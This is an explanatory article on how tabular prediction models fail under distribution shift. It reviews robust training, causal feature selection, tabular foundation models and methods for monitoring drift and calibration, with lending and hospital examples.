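Ordinary training minimises the average error on past records, so the model it selects can still do badly on a small group or depend on a pattern that will not last. Some proposed remedies change what training minimises, and others restrict which inputs the model can use. Newer ones adapt the model to the cases it is used on, or replace it with a tabular foundation model.

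### Training for the worst case

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) divides the training records into groups, such as regions, and looks for the model whose worst group does best:

minimise over models *f*: the maximum over groups *g* of (average loss of *f* in group *g*)

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, state the goal as minimizing the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions, on the worst possible mix of the groups. This is equivalent to minimizing the largest loss of any single group, because the loss on a mix is a weighted average of the groups' losses and can't exceed the largest of them.

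Suppose a lender has records on 900 city borrowers and 100 rural ones, and can choose between two models.

| Error rate | City | Rural | 10% rural | 50% rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 40% | 13.0% | 25.0% |
| Model B | 18% | 22% | 18.4% | 20.0% |

Ordinary training selects model A and Group DRO selects model B. Model B makes fewer errors than model A when more than about 31% of borrowers are rural, and more errors below that share. Group DRO also gives no guarantee for people who belong to neither group. TableShift's held-out populations are likewise outside the training groups. Emergency patients, for example, are not a mix of patients from the other 20 admission sources.

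Label Group DRO treats the two outcomes as the groups, which pushes sensitivity and specificity closer together. A model with equal sensitivity and specificity has no accuracy gap under strict label shift, but it may still be poor. On TableShift's food stamps task, Label Group DRO's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 75.2% in a new region, while CatBoost's fell from 84.9% to 82.5%. Label Group DRO had the smaller gap but was 7.3 points less accurate there.

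Plain distributionally robust optimization (DRO) doesn't require the training data to be divided into groups. One version concentrates on the training cases with the highest losses. But many of those cases may be hard because nothing in the record could have predicted their outcomes, as when a borrower later lost her job. Training harder on such cases does little to improve the model, which may be part of the reason DRO did no better than giving every case the same prediction on the credit and blood pressure tasks.

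### Looking for patterns that hold everywhere

Domain generalization methods compare several training populations and try to keep only what those populations have in common. The methods differ in what they assume will stay the same in a new population. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) points out that a builder with no data from the new population has to make some assumption of this kind.

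DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) trains one network to predict the outcome and a second to identify, from the first network's internal features, which population a case came from. It also trains the first network to make the second less accurate. CORAL instead penalises differences between populations in the variances and correlations of the network's features. Both methods can remove useful information when base rates differ. If 20% of borrowers default in one region and 60% in another, any feature that perfectly separates defaulters from other borrowers must have a different distribution in each region, so making the distributions match would prevent perfect separation.

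*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced a training method, IRM, that allows the distributions to differ between populations. It looks for features from which the same final rule gives the best predictions in every training population. Suppose one hospital orders HbA1c tests selectively, and the patients it tests return less often, while another hospital tests routinely, so having a test doesn't help predict returns. IRM should give the test less weight. But if both training hospitals test selectively, their records contain no sign that the pattern will fail elsewhere.

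*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) analyses when IRM should help. IRM may have no advantage over ordinary training under covariate shift, but it can do better when an unrecorded factor affects both the inputs and the outcome, or when some inputs are effects of the outcome. The experiments used versions of a handwritten-digit dataset in which colour gave misleading clues about the digit. IRM beat ordinary training on every version except the one with covariate shift.

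### The results on TableShift

None of these methods reliably beat boosted trees in the 2023 benchmark. Gardner and colleagues found weak evidence that some of them narrowed the shift gap, but mainly by lowering accuracy on the training population rather than raising it on the new one. The table gives results for two tasks with several training populations. In the first, models predict which colleges have low completion rates and are tested on types of college absent from training. In the second, they predict a diabetes diagnosis and are tested on people of a different race from those in training.

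| Method | Colleges: accuracy before and after | Gap (points) | Diabetes: accuracy before and after | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 95.7%, 88.5% | −7.2 | 87.7%, 83.3% | −4.4 |
| XGBoost | 94.2%, 83.0% | −11.2 | 87.7%, 83.2% | −4.5 |
| Simple neural network (MLP) | 94.7%, 84.5% | −10.2 | 87.7%, 83.2% | −4.5 |
| DRO | 95.0%, 86.2% | −8.8 | 87.6%, 83.2% | −4.4 |
| Group DRO | 94.4%, 82.9% | −11.5 | 87.7%, 83.2% | −4.5 |
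| CORAL | 92.2%, 79.5% | −12.7 | 87.4%, 83.2% | −4.2 |
| DANN | 89.4%, 78.0% | −11.4 | 87.3%, 82.6% | −4.7 |
| IRM | 87.9%, 74.6% | −13.3 | 87.3%, 82.6% | −4.7 |

CORAL has the smallest gap on the diabetes task only because it was less accurate before the shift. After the shift it was no more accurate than XGBoost. IRM and DANN lost 4.7 points on this task, the same amount the diabetes rate changed, so they probably predicted "no diabetes" for nearly everyone. On the college task, the domain generalization methods did not narrow the gap, and IRM ended up 13.9 points behind CatBoost.

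The comparison with trees is a little unfair to the robust methods, because DRO and Group DRO were used to train a simple neural network. Compared with the same network under ordinary training, DRO gained 1.7 points on the new colleges, which could be chance, and Group DRO lost 1.6. A few trials that combined robust training with more complex networks gave similar results.

The tuning rule also put the robust methods at a disadvantage. It selected settings by their accuracy on the training population, so it would have ruled out a setting that lost some accuracy there but gained more elsewhere. But a builder with no data from the new population has no better way to choose. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* found a similar result for images, where no method systematically beat ordinary training.

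### Using only causes of the outcome

Another way to look for a lasting pattern is to base predictions only on factors that cause the outcome. Smoking can raise the risk of diabetes in any state. Health insurance can also indicate diabetes, because people who face large medical bills have a reason to get covered, but that link depends on insurance law and may disappear when the law changes.

A theorem shows that if the recorded facts include every direct cause of the outcome, and the way those causes produce the outcome never changes, then a model that uses only those causes has the lowest error anyone can guarantee against arbitrarily large changes in the other facts. This guarantee covers the worst case, so a model that uses all the facts may do much better when the change is mild.

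In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the idea on 16 tasks. Fourteen were TableShift's tasks other than credit, and two concerned poverty and health care use. With help from published research and a medical practitioner, they sorted the inputs for each task. They called an input causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A wider "arguably causal" set added inputs that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. For diabetes, education and past smoking were causal, while obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can make people gain weight.

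The researchers trained about 42,000 models. On all 16 tasks, models that used every available fact were the most accurate in both the old and the new population, allowing for sampling error. Models limited to the wider causal set came second, and those limited to the strict set came last. On seven tasks, the strict-set models did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. Their shift gaps were not clearly smaller either, except on deaths in hospital, where they again predicted the same outcome for everyone.

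Five tasks included facts that were probably effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure in the diabetes task. Models that used only these facts were nearly useless, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in the new population. But adding these facts to the causes improved accuracy in the new population on all five tasks. IRM and four other causal training methods were tested on the eight tasks with enough training populations, and none ever beat an ordinary model that used the wider causal set.

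The two researchers may have sorted some inputs wrongly, so they moved single inputs in and out of the sets and tried 500 random selections per task. Almost none of these alternatives did better than using every input. The exception was ASSISTments, the tutoring task whose large loss the base rate could not explain. There, models did better in new schools without the column for the skill being tested, such as rounding. This gives little support to causal selection, since the skill obviously affects whether a pupil gets the answer right.

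In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that Nastl and Hardt's study did not really test the theory. Many of the variables the study labelled causal had a different link to the outcome in the new population, while the links for many of the other variables hardly changed. In the public insurance task, for example, age and difficulty with seeing or remembering were labelled causal, but their links to the outcome changed. A correct and complete set of causes should keep the same link to the outcome, so either the labels were wrong or important causes were missing from the data.

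The insurance task was also a hard test for causal selection, because at least two of the eight causal columns, difficulty seeing and difficulty remembering, contain no "yes" in the training data.

Machlanski and colleagues support their argument with simulated data in which causal selection wins. A simplified version is

outcome = *x* + *s* × *r* + noise

Here *x* is the cause, *r* is another fact, and *s* is the strength of the link between *r* and the outcome. Both facts and the noise vary independently, each with a variance of 1. In the training data *s* is 1, so a model that uses both facts predicts *x* + *r*, while a causal model predicts *x*. In a new population, their average squared errors are (1 − *s*)² + 1 and *s*² + 1, respectively. If *s* stays at 1, the full model's error is 1 and the causal model's is 2. If *s* reverses to −1, the full model's error rises to 5 and the causal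 model's is still 2. The errors are equal at *s* = ½, so in this example the link has to lose more than half its strength before leaving out *r* makes predictions more accurate.

The simulation is better evidence for dropping unstable facts than for dropping non-causal ones, because *r* also helps to produce the outcome. A builder needs outcomes from the new population to find out which facts are unstable, so the reply defends the theory without giving a lender or hospital a way to use it. Nastl and Hardt largely agree with the reply about the theory, saying that their results do not contradict it but that ordinary tables of data seldom meet its assumptions.

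Missing causes may also explain why using all the recorded variables works so well. *When Shift Happens* (2025) argues that unrecorded factors often affect both the inputs and the outcome, and that populations differ in how common those factors are. For example, a town's prosperity might affect both incomes and loan defaults but be missing from the lender's data. A borrower's postcode does not cause default, but it can indicate how prosperous the town is. Including it can therefore turn part of a concept shift into a covariate shift, much as recording language helped a California income model in Puerto Rico. In *When Shifts Happen*, a talk on the same research, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues report that XGBoost's accuracy in new populations was 69.9% with the strict causes, 76.7% with the wider set and 77.0% with all the variables.

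### Adapting to new cases without their outcomes

Once a model is in use, the builder can see the recorded facts about new cases, even if their outcomes are still unknown. AdapTable, a method for tabular data published in 2024, uses those facts in two steps. It first corrects the model's confidence to account for shifts in the columns, then moves the predictions towards an estimate of the new base rate.

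AdapTable reports an improvement of up to 16% on the credit task. This task is easy to improve on because XGBoost did 13.8 points worse on the new applicants than predicting the same outcome for all of them would have, using whichever outcome scored better. A method could therefore make a large gain without learning anything about individual borrowers.

Unlabelled cases also cannot reveal a change that leaves the inputs unchanged. Some methods of this kind go badly wrong when their assumptions fail. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have seen them flip the labels, so that the model separates two groups of people correctly but assigns each group the other's outcome.

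### Tabular foundation models

In the July 2026 test by Loza and colleagues on the credit, voting and childhood lead tasks, nine tabular foundation models still lost between 0.003 and 0.060 of AUC when populations or conditions changed. These models had been trained on millions of other tables, which might have helped them learn which patterns last.

That smaller loss can't be compared directly with the 22.6 points of accuracy that LightGBM lost on the credit task, because the two figures measure different things. On that task, the foundation models had AUCs of about 0.70 to 0.74 before the shift. With a 50% cutoff, a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.72, whose scores follow bell curves of equal width for the two outcomes, would flag about 19% of positives and pass 96% of negatives. It would be 76% accurate when 25.5% of cases are positive. If the share of positives rose to 56.9% and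 the model still ranked cases equally well, its accuracy would drop to 52%. A foundation model could thus lose 24 points of accuracy on this task with no loss of AUC. Loza and colleagues' results suggest that the models can still rank cases fairly well after the shift, but not that a lender could keep its old cutoff.

Loza and colleagues report that every model got worse, yet they also mention that a few improved slightly on some datasets. They conclude that pretraining on real tables brings higher AUCs but not smaller losses, and they count the TabPFN models as pretrained on real tables. However, Kim and colleagues and *When to Trust a PFN* both describe TabPFN's pretraining tables as synthetic, and Loza and colleagues say the same of TabFM, another model in their "real" group. Their comparison is therefore between families of models, and is weak evidence about the effects of real and synthetic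 data.

Their voting data also differ from the original benchmark's, with about 70,000 survey responses from elections since 1948 instead of 8,280 rows. Two of the nine models, TabFM and LimiX, needed too much computing power to run on this larger dataset. Computing power would be a greater obstacle on the insurance task, which has 4 million training rows.

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, compared TabPFN v2 with six other models on nine datasets from WhyShift and TableShift. XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both concept shift and covariate shift, though its lead was smaller under covariate shift. Among the seven models, CatBoost had the best average rank across four measures, at 2.0, followed by XGBoost at 2.25, while TabPFN v2 had 4.25. The researchers recommend TabPFN v2 for small datasets with covariate shift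 and balanced outcomes. Some of the datasets they tested had up to 50,000 rows, more than the 10,000 or so that TabPFN v2 was built for.

Newer foundation models have caught up with tree-based models such as XGBoost but barely surpass them. Kim and colleagues trained models to predict who had a high income in one US state and tested them in another. Averaged over three pairs of states, with each group of people counted equally, XGBoost was right 78.2% of the time. The 2026 models TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5 were right 78.2% and 78.3% of the time, and TabFM was right 78.3% of the time.

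### Foundation models built or adjusted for shift

TabPFN is pretrained on generated tables whose labelled rows and test rows come from the same process, so its predictions assume that new cases will resemble old ones. Drift-Resilient TabPFN, from 2024, is instead pretrained on tables from simulated processes that change over time. The aim is for the model to detect trends in real records and extrapolate them.

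*When to Trust a PFN* reports an independent test on 14 datasets. The drift-resilient version lowered accuracy on shifted data by 1.4 points on average, and by 2.2 points on the datasets where shift did real harm. The three datasets on which it clearly lowered accuracy are all collections of images. This version was built for changes over time, which were not the main kind of shift tested, so a lender with dated records might do better with it. Still, the result is a good reason to check for harm before and after adapting a model.

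Kim and colleagues' method, DR-TFM, is closer to Group DRO. A model like TabPFN predicts a new case by giving each labelled row a weight, called attention, and adding up the weights for each outcome. If most labelled rows come from a majority group, the prediction for a minority case may depend mainly on rows unlike it. In their simulation, only 23% of the attention for a typical minority case went to its own group. DR-TFM raised this share to 56% by retraining the part of the network that controls attention, which makes up 0.016% of TabPFN-3. It finds the groups itself by clustering similar rows with the same outcome. A second version trains against mixtures of the model's predictions from different subsets of the training rows.

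They measured success by worst-group accuracy. For each recorded trait with two values, they split people into four groups by trait and outcome and took the lowest of the four accuracies. They then averaged these lowest accuracies over several traits. The table gives the results for the income task, including DistPFN, which adjusts TabPFN's predictions for a changed base rate.

| Worst-group accuracy | Arizona to Massachusetts | Massachusetts to Michigan | Michigan to Arizona |
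|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 62.0% | 72.0% | 59.0% |
| TabPFN-3 | 61.6% | 71.9% | 59.1% |
| DistPFN | 65.2% | 71.6% | 58.6% |
| DR-TFM, estimated groups | 69.7% | 66.4% | 68.8% |
| DR-TFM, mixed predictions | 73.8% | 70.5% | 71.4% |

Both versions of DR-TFM helped the worst group a good deal in two transfers and hurt it in the one from Massachusetts to Michigan. A builder could have predicted whether each transfer would help or hurt by testing the method within the training state. In Kim and colleagues' single-state tests, the first version raised worst-group accuracy from 59.9% to 70.4% in Arizona and from 63.5% to 71.9% in Michigan, but lowered it from 77.0% to 70.9% in Massachusetts. The method seems to help when the original model's accuracy is very uneven across groups and to do harm when it is already fairly even, although three transfers are not many to judge by.

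The gains also depend on the measure. Since the groups are split by outcome, a model that misses many high earners has a low worst-group score even if it is right about most people. Lowering the cutoff for predicting a high income would raise that score too, without retraining, but overall accuracy might fall, especially where high earners are rare.

### When a few labelled cases do more than a new method

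All these methods are meant to compensate for missing outcomes from the new population, but sometimes it is easier to collect some of those outcomes. Kostin and colleagues studied how much a small number of labelled cases can help when a model builder already has plenty of old records and several candidate models.

Their example is a skin cancer model that will be used on a new group of patients. One version uses only causes of the disease. Another also uses a symptom, which will help if it indicates cancer in the new patients as it did in the old ones, but may mislead if it doesn't. Nobody knows in advance whether it will, but labelled cases from the new patients can show this.

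For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove how many cases this takes. With *n* labelled cases and *k* candidates, a careful procedure can find the best candidate if its error in the new population is lower than the others' by at least roughly

log(*k*) / *n*

This assumes that there are enough old records to fit each candidate well and that the inputs have not shifted too far. If the margin is much smaller than that, no procedure can reliably benefit from the candidates. The simpler method of testing each candidate on the labelled cases may require a margin of about 1/√*n*. Detecting a margin one-tenth as large takes ten times as many cases with the careful procedure and may take a hundred times as many with the simple test.

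Large shifts tend to produce large gaps between models, so labelled cases are most useful where the shift hurts performance most. On the credit task, CatBoost beat XGBoost by 15.1 points on the new applicants, although XGBoost did better on the in-distribution test. A lender who compared the two using outcomes for 100 of the new applicants would pick CatBoost more than nine times in ten. None of the robust training methods tested on that task improved performance as much as this choice would. The same 100 outcomes would also give a rough estimate of the new base rate.

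On the voting task, 100 labelled cases would be almost useless for choosing a model. In the South, the simple neural network beat XGBoost by only 0.9 points. If their predictions differed for one respondent in ten, a pollster would need about 5,000 respondents with known outcomes to tell with any confidence which model was more accurate. There is also much less to gain from choosing the best model, because every reasonable model did about equally well.

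How soon the outcomes arrive matters as much as how many there are. A health department can check whether its blood pressure model suits a new town by measuring 100 people in a few days, but Dana's lender has to wait two years for its outcomes. Until then, it can only use the old records to choose a model, and a well-tuned tree model that uses all the available facts has so far been hard to beat on those records.

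## How to notice that a model is failing

While waiting for outcomes, lenders, hospitals and other users can check whether new cases differ from the old ones. This check can flag changes that don't harm the model's accuracy, and it can miss changes that do.

### How long each outcome takes

| Model predicts | Wait for the outcome | What the user can check sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 24 months after the loan | Applications, scores, first missed payments |
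| Hospital readmission | 30 days after discharge | Patient records, number of alerts |
| High blood pressure | Days if someone measures it, perhaps years if the outcome is a diagnosis | Age and other risk factors |
| Public coverage | Days from a state's enrolment file, until the following year from a Census survey | Incomes, jobs, changes in the law |
| Voter turnout | Weeks or months after the election, when states update their voting records | New registrations, early votes |

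Once the outcomes are known, the user can compare them with the predictions. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5% over 12 months. If the model is accurate, about five of them should default, but nine or more would default by chance about 6% of the time, so 100 customers can reveal only a large error.

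Checking a model too early makes it look worse or better than it is. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict readmission within 30 days and reviews its September discharges on 1 October. Patients who went home on 30 September have had only one day to come back, so the observed readmission rate will be too low and the model will seem to overestimate risk. The hospital should count only patients whose 30 days are over. A lender can see missed payments within months, but it can't use them to identify a borrower who will lose her job in the second year.

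### Comparing new inputs with old ones

To calculate the population stability index (PSI), a lender divides applicants into bands by score, or by one recorded fact such as income. It then compares the share of applicants now in each band, *P*, with the share when it built the model, *q*:

PSI = sum over all bands of (*P* − *q*) × ln(*P*/*q*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if no share has changed, and a rise or fall in any share adds to it. Suppose Dana's lender uses three bands and refuses applicants in the highest one.

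| Predicted risk | Share before (*q*) | Share now (*P*) | *P* − *q* | ln(*P*/*q*) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 50% | 35% | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.054 |
| 10% to 20% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 20% | 20% | 35% | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.084 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.137 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and more than 0.25 a substantial one. The lender's PSI of 0.137 therefore counts as a small change, even though the lender now refuses 35% of applicants instead of 20%.

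The rule also ignores the number of applicants and bands. With 100 applicants and ten equal bands, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.1 more than a third of the time. The rule can also miss real shifts. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated a shift with a PSI of about 0.25, and 27.5% of the simulated samples fell below the 0.25 cutoff. If a band was empty in the old data, a single new applicant in it makes the PSI infinite.

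Two-sample tests take the number of cases into account by calculating how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both samples came from the same population. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the shares of old and new cases at or below each value of a column and uses the largest gap. With very large samples, however, such tests detect differences too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two samples of 100,000 customers, with 50% men in the old one and 50.5% in the new one. The difference is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.15%, but few lenders would rebuild a model because of a change of half a percentage point.

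Checking one column at a time also misses changes in how columns relate to each other. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are young and half have low incomes, both last year and this year. If the young applicants had the low incomes last year and the older applicants have them now, neither column's distribution has changed. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this change because it compares whole rows. It uses the average similarity between pairs of old rows, between pairs of new rows, and between old and new rows. If both samples come from the same population, the three averages should be about equal. To find out how large a difference chance can produce, the analyst shuffles the rows between the two samples many times and recalculates MMD each time.

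In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial changes into a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, and tried five tests for detecting them. With strong changes, a fast version of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) flagged 80.4% of the changed segments and 3.2% of the unchanged ones. It was unreliable with weak changes, which altered less than 0.6% of the rows. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test applied to each column separately flagged every segment, changed or not, because some columns behaved like ID numbers. Those columns always differed between the two samples because of how the researchers had drawn the samples.

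These results are weak evidence about monitoring inputs alone, because the tests also used an artificial outcome column, which a lender would not have for new applicants.

### False alarms and missed changes

A large change in inputs can leave a model's accuracy untouched. If the model's error rate for each kind of case stays the same, then

change in overall error = sum over kinds of case of (new share − old share) × error rate

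A monitor of a model's inputs measures how much applicants have changed, not how often the model is wrong about them. Suppose a lender's model is wrong about 10% of applicants with long credit histories and 30% of those with short ones. If the share with short histories rises from 20% to 40%, the overall error rate rises by four points. If the lender instead opens a branch on the coast, and coastal applicants with long histories replace inland applicants who also have long histories, the error rate may not change. The monitor could easily react more strongly to the new branch than to the rise in short histories.

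Du Pisanie and colleagues simulated a population in which applicants had fewer recent credit enquiries but more credit cards with other lenders. The PSI was about 0.10 for enquiries and 0.20 for cards, but the two changes nearly cancelled out, so the average default risk only fell from 9.9% to 9.7%. In another simulation, six inputs changed by about five percentage points each and the average risk rose to 10.7%, but none of the six had a PSI above 0.025. A lender following the rule of thumb would have investigated the first population but not the second.

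Concept shift, such as Carl's new eligibility for Medicaid, causes the opposite error, in which the model becomes less accurate but a monitor of its inputs doesn't detect the problem. Such a monitor calculates a number from a batch of records and raises an alarm if that number is unusual. If the records are distributed as before, the number is too, so the monitor raises an alarm no more often than in an ordinary month. Monitoring the model's predictions doesn't help either, because the model calculates them from the same records.

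Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that detecting a change in the link between inputs and outcome typically requires known outcomes. Such a change often comes with some change in the inputs, however. A recession makes borrowers riskier than past borrowers with the same records, but it also lowers the incomes that new applicants report. Monitoring inputs may therefore give an early warning of a recession, though it will not show how much default risks have risen.

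### A disagreement test for foundation models

*When to Trust a PFN* introduced CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), a shift detector for tabular foundation models that is meant to react to harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones. It needs no outcomes for the new cases. It relies on the idea that if new cases resemble old ones, it is hard to change the model's answers about the new cases without making its answers about the old ones worse.

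Suppose Dana's lender uses TabPFN and wants to check a batch of 128 new applications. It sets aside an anchor set, a small group of past borrowers whose outcomes are known and whose records the model doesn't use as context. It also stores the model's predictions for the 128 applicants. It then retrains the last part of the network for 50 short steps, both to predict the anchor borrowers' outcomes correctly and to contradict the stored predictions for the new applicants. For a yes-or-no outcome, contradicting them means training on the stored predictions with every answer reversed. Finally, the lender records the anchor loss, a penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions on the anchor set.

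If the new applicants resemble past borrowers, reversing the network's answers about them conflicts with doing well on the anchor set, so the anchor loss stays high. If they are very different, the network can do both, which is why an unusually low anchor loss is a warning sign. To learn what is usual, the lender runs the same procedure on 50 batches of past cases, starting from the original network each time. The lender raises an alarm if the new batch's anchor loss is below the 5th percentile of those results.

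For a batch from the old population, the chance of a false alarm has an upper bound:

false-alarm rate ≤ α + 1/(*K* + 1)

With α = 5% and *K* = 50 comparison batches, the bound is about 7%. It does not limit alarms about real but harmless shifts. It also assumes that the lender fixes all the settings in advance. In their main experiments, the researchers instead chose the learning rate (the size of each training step) partly by looking at data they knew had shifted. With a fixed learning rate, average detection was similar, and false alarms on unshifted data stayed close to the bound.

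The researchers tested CALD with TabPFN and TabICL on 14 datasets and compared it with 15 other methods. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which gave seven harmful shifts and seven harmless ones. The table shows how often four of the methods raised an alarm, averaged over the datasets in each group. The "Confidence" method tracks the probability a model assigns to its most likely answer.

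| Method | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Confidence | 95% | 55% |
| MMD | 94% | 83% |

CALD with TabICL has the best balance of the four, but its advantage over the much simpler confidence check comes almost entirely from one dataset, Adult Income. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points there, and CALD never raised an alarm, while the confidence check always did. On the other six harmless shifts, both raised an alarm about half the time. On hospital readmission of diabetic patients, CALD raised an alarm at least 92% of the time with either model, even though accuracy rose by 2.3 points.

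Only two of the seven harmful shifts involved ordinary tables. The other five used images or text that another network had first turned into columns of numbers. The shift in one of the two tables, on heart disease, was the only harmful one that CALD often missed with both models, detecting it 71% of the time. The "harmless" group includes a bank marketing dataset on which accuracy fell by 4.4 points, a drop that some users would want an alarm for.

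The researchers also proved that a sufficiently severe shift lowers the average anchor loss, as the method requires. They estimated whether ten of their datasets met the theorem's condition and acknowledge that none did. On nine of the ten, the two training aims conflicted less on shifted data than on unshifted data, so the explanation seems sound. But for shifts of realistic size, a lender can rely only on these experiments and has no guarantee that CALD will work.

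One proposal is to raise an alarm only if the model's confidence has also fallen. This extra condition can remove false alarms and never adds any, but it can also remove correct ones, because a model may stay confident while it becomes less accurate.

### Checking calibration as outcomes arrive

Once outcomes are known, calibration is often the first thing to check, because it can worsen while the model still ranks people by risk as well as before. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes kidney injury models in which this happened.

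Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, monitored calibration with a curve that changes as outcomes come in. A simple version is

ln(actual odds) = *a* + *b* × ln(predicted odds)

For a perfectly calibrated model, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. After each outcome, the program moves *a* and *b* slightly towards values that fit that patient better, so the curve gradually reflects recent patients more closely. If the model gives Ray a 20% risk of readmission and the current curve converts this to 15%, the estimated calibration error is five percentage points.

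A method called adaptive windowing, or Adwin, then looks for a rise in these errors. It splits the recent sequence at many points and compares the average error before and after each one. If the later average is clearly higher, it raises an alarm and discards the older part. The remaining cases can be used to update the model. In earlier simulations by members of the same group, most of these cases came from after the drift had begun.

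An alternative is to use a window of fixed size. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of hospital patients with COVID-19, used the latest 2,000 patients. A smaller window follows a fast-changing epidemic more closely but may contain too few patients to fit a model, while a larger one includes data from conditions that no longer apply.

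Davis and colleagues tested their system on 1.7 million operations at Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained random forests on operations from 2013 to predict death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission within 30 days, then followed the models from 2014 to 2023. After each alarm, they used a statistical procedure to determine whether and how to recalibrate the model.

| Outcome within 30 days | Recalibrations | When | Result |
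|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | 2014, 2018 | Calibration stabilised, accuracy not restored |
| Pneumonia | 4 | 2014, 2016, 2020 (twice) | Calibration stabilised, accuracy not restored |
| Readmission | 6 | 2014 (twice), 2017, 2018, 2020 (twice) | Calibration and accuracy both restored |

All three models needed recalibrating in their first year, so a hospital that planned its first review for 2015 would have been too late. Some of these early corrections may have fixed errors that were there from the start rather than drift, since the pneumonia model already predicted about 8% too many cases among test patients from 2013.

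Recalibration reduced the readmission model's sensitivity to below its original level. This is probably because readmissions had fallen from 9.3% of operations to 7.3%, so the old model overestimated risk and put more patients above the fixed threshold of 8.8%. The old model therefore caught more of the patients who later returned, but also raised more false alarms. A hospital that monitored only sensitivity would have thought the old model was improving.

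Adwin is one of many drift detectors, and they are hard to compare because in most real data nobody knows exactly when drift began. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore shuffled seven real datasets and inserted changes at known points. They compared 14 detectors and counted an alarm as correct only if it came within a set time of the change. SEED, STEPD and ABCD did best overall. Choosing a detector's settings by testing them on other datasets worked significantly better than keeping the defaults, so a hospital that installs a detector should first test it on changes the hospital has inserted itself. A detector that waits for more data tends to be more accurate, but it leaves the faulty model in use for longer.

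### Seven hospitals in Toronto

A research team in Toronto combined retraining with monitoring that doesn't require outcome data. They used ten years of records from more than 143,000 patients on general medicine wards at seven academic and community hospitals. Their monitor used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare a model's outputs for recent patients with its outputs for earlier ones.

The monitor detected differences between the two kinds of hospital, changes during the COVID-19 pandemic, and shifts involving younger patients and people admitted from nursing homes or acute care. Another shift came from hospitals adopting a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage.

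Some of the shifts the team studied reduced accuracy. A model trained at academic hospitals was less accurate at community hospitals. When doctors ordered fewer BNP and D-dimer tests, which help diagnose heart failure and blood clots, accuracy fell for some groups, including patients with respiratory or neurological disorders.

The team tried two remedies. The first was transfer learning, in which they trained a model at one kind of hospital and then continued its training at the other. Community hospitals gained most from models trained on community patients at either stage. The second was training on all seven hospitals together, which improved overall performance, but not equally for every group of patients.

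Continual learning, in which an alarm triggered an update with recent data, worked better than leaving the model unchanged, especially during the pandemic. The best version updated every 120 days with data from the latest 60 days. More frequent updates or longer training periods risked fitting the model to noise or losing older patterns that still held. Updating with data from all recent patients also worked better than using only those who had the outcome or only those whose outcome the model had predicted correctly.

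The comparison with an unchanged model shows that updating helped, but not that updating after an alarm worked better than updating on a fixed schedule would have. Retraining also requires known outcomes, even though the monitor does not. A hospital can usually get outcomes for patients from the past few months, but Dana's lender did not yet have them for last spring's loans, so it could not retrain on those loans however quickly its monitor reacted. All seven hospitals were in one region, so the best update schedule may be different elsewhere.

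### Small groups, missing outcomes and unchanged records

A monitor that averages over everyone can miss a failure in a small group. In the study by Davis and colleagues, the pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but further for Black patients. Recalibrating the model for the whole population improved its accuracy for both groups without closing the gap. It also improved calibration more for men, who had 91% of the operations, than for women.

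Monitoring each group separately requires enough people in each. Even with 1.7 million operations, Davis and colleagues could track only some racial groups from quarter to quarter. Suppose a hospital discharges 40 patients a month from one minority group, and the model predicts that 20% will return, but the true rate has risen to 28%. The hospital would need about 210 patients, or five months of data, for an 80% chance of detecting the error with a standard test. If it ran such tests on ten groups and nothing had changed, it would still have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm each time it checked.

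Missing outcomes can completely hide one kind of error. Refused applicants have no repayment record, so a lender can discover that its model approves too many bad borrowers but not that it refuses too many good ones. If the model starts to overestimate risk, the loans it still approves may perform very well, and the lender may conclude that the model is working.

As with statins, acting on a prediction changes the outcome. Suppose Ray and similar patients have a 30% risk of returning to the hospital, and a nurse's phone call lowers it to 20%. Calibration monitoring will show that the model overestimates their risk by ten percentage points. If the hospital corrects the scores to 20%, these patients may drop off the nurse's call list, and their risk would then go back to 30%. To avoid this, the hospital has to record who received a call and account for it when checking the model.

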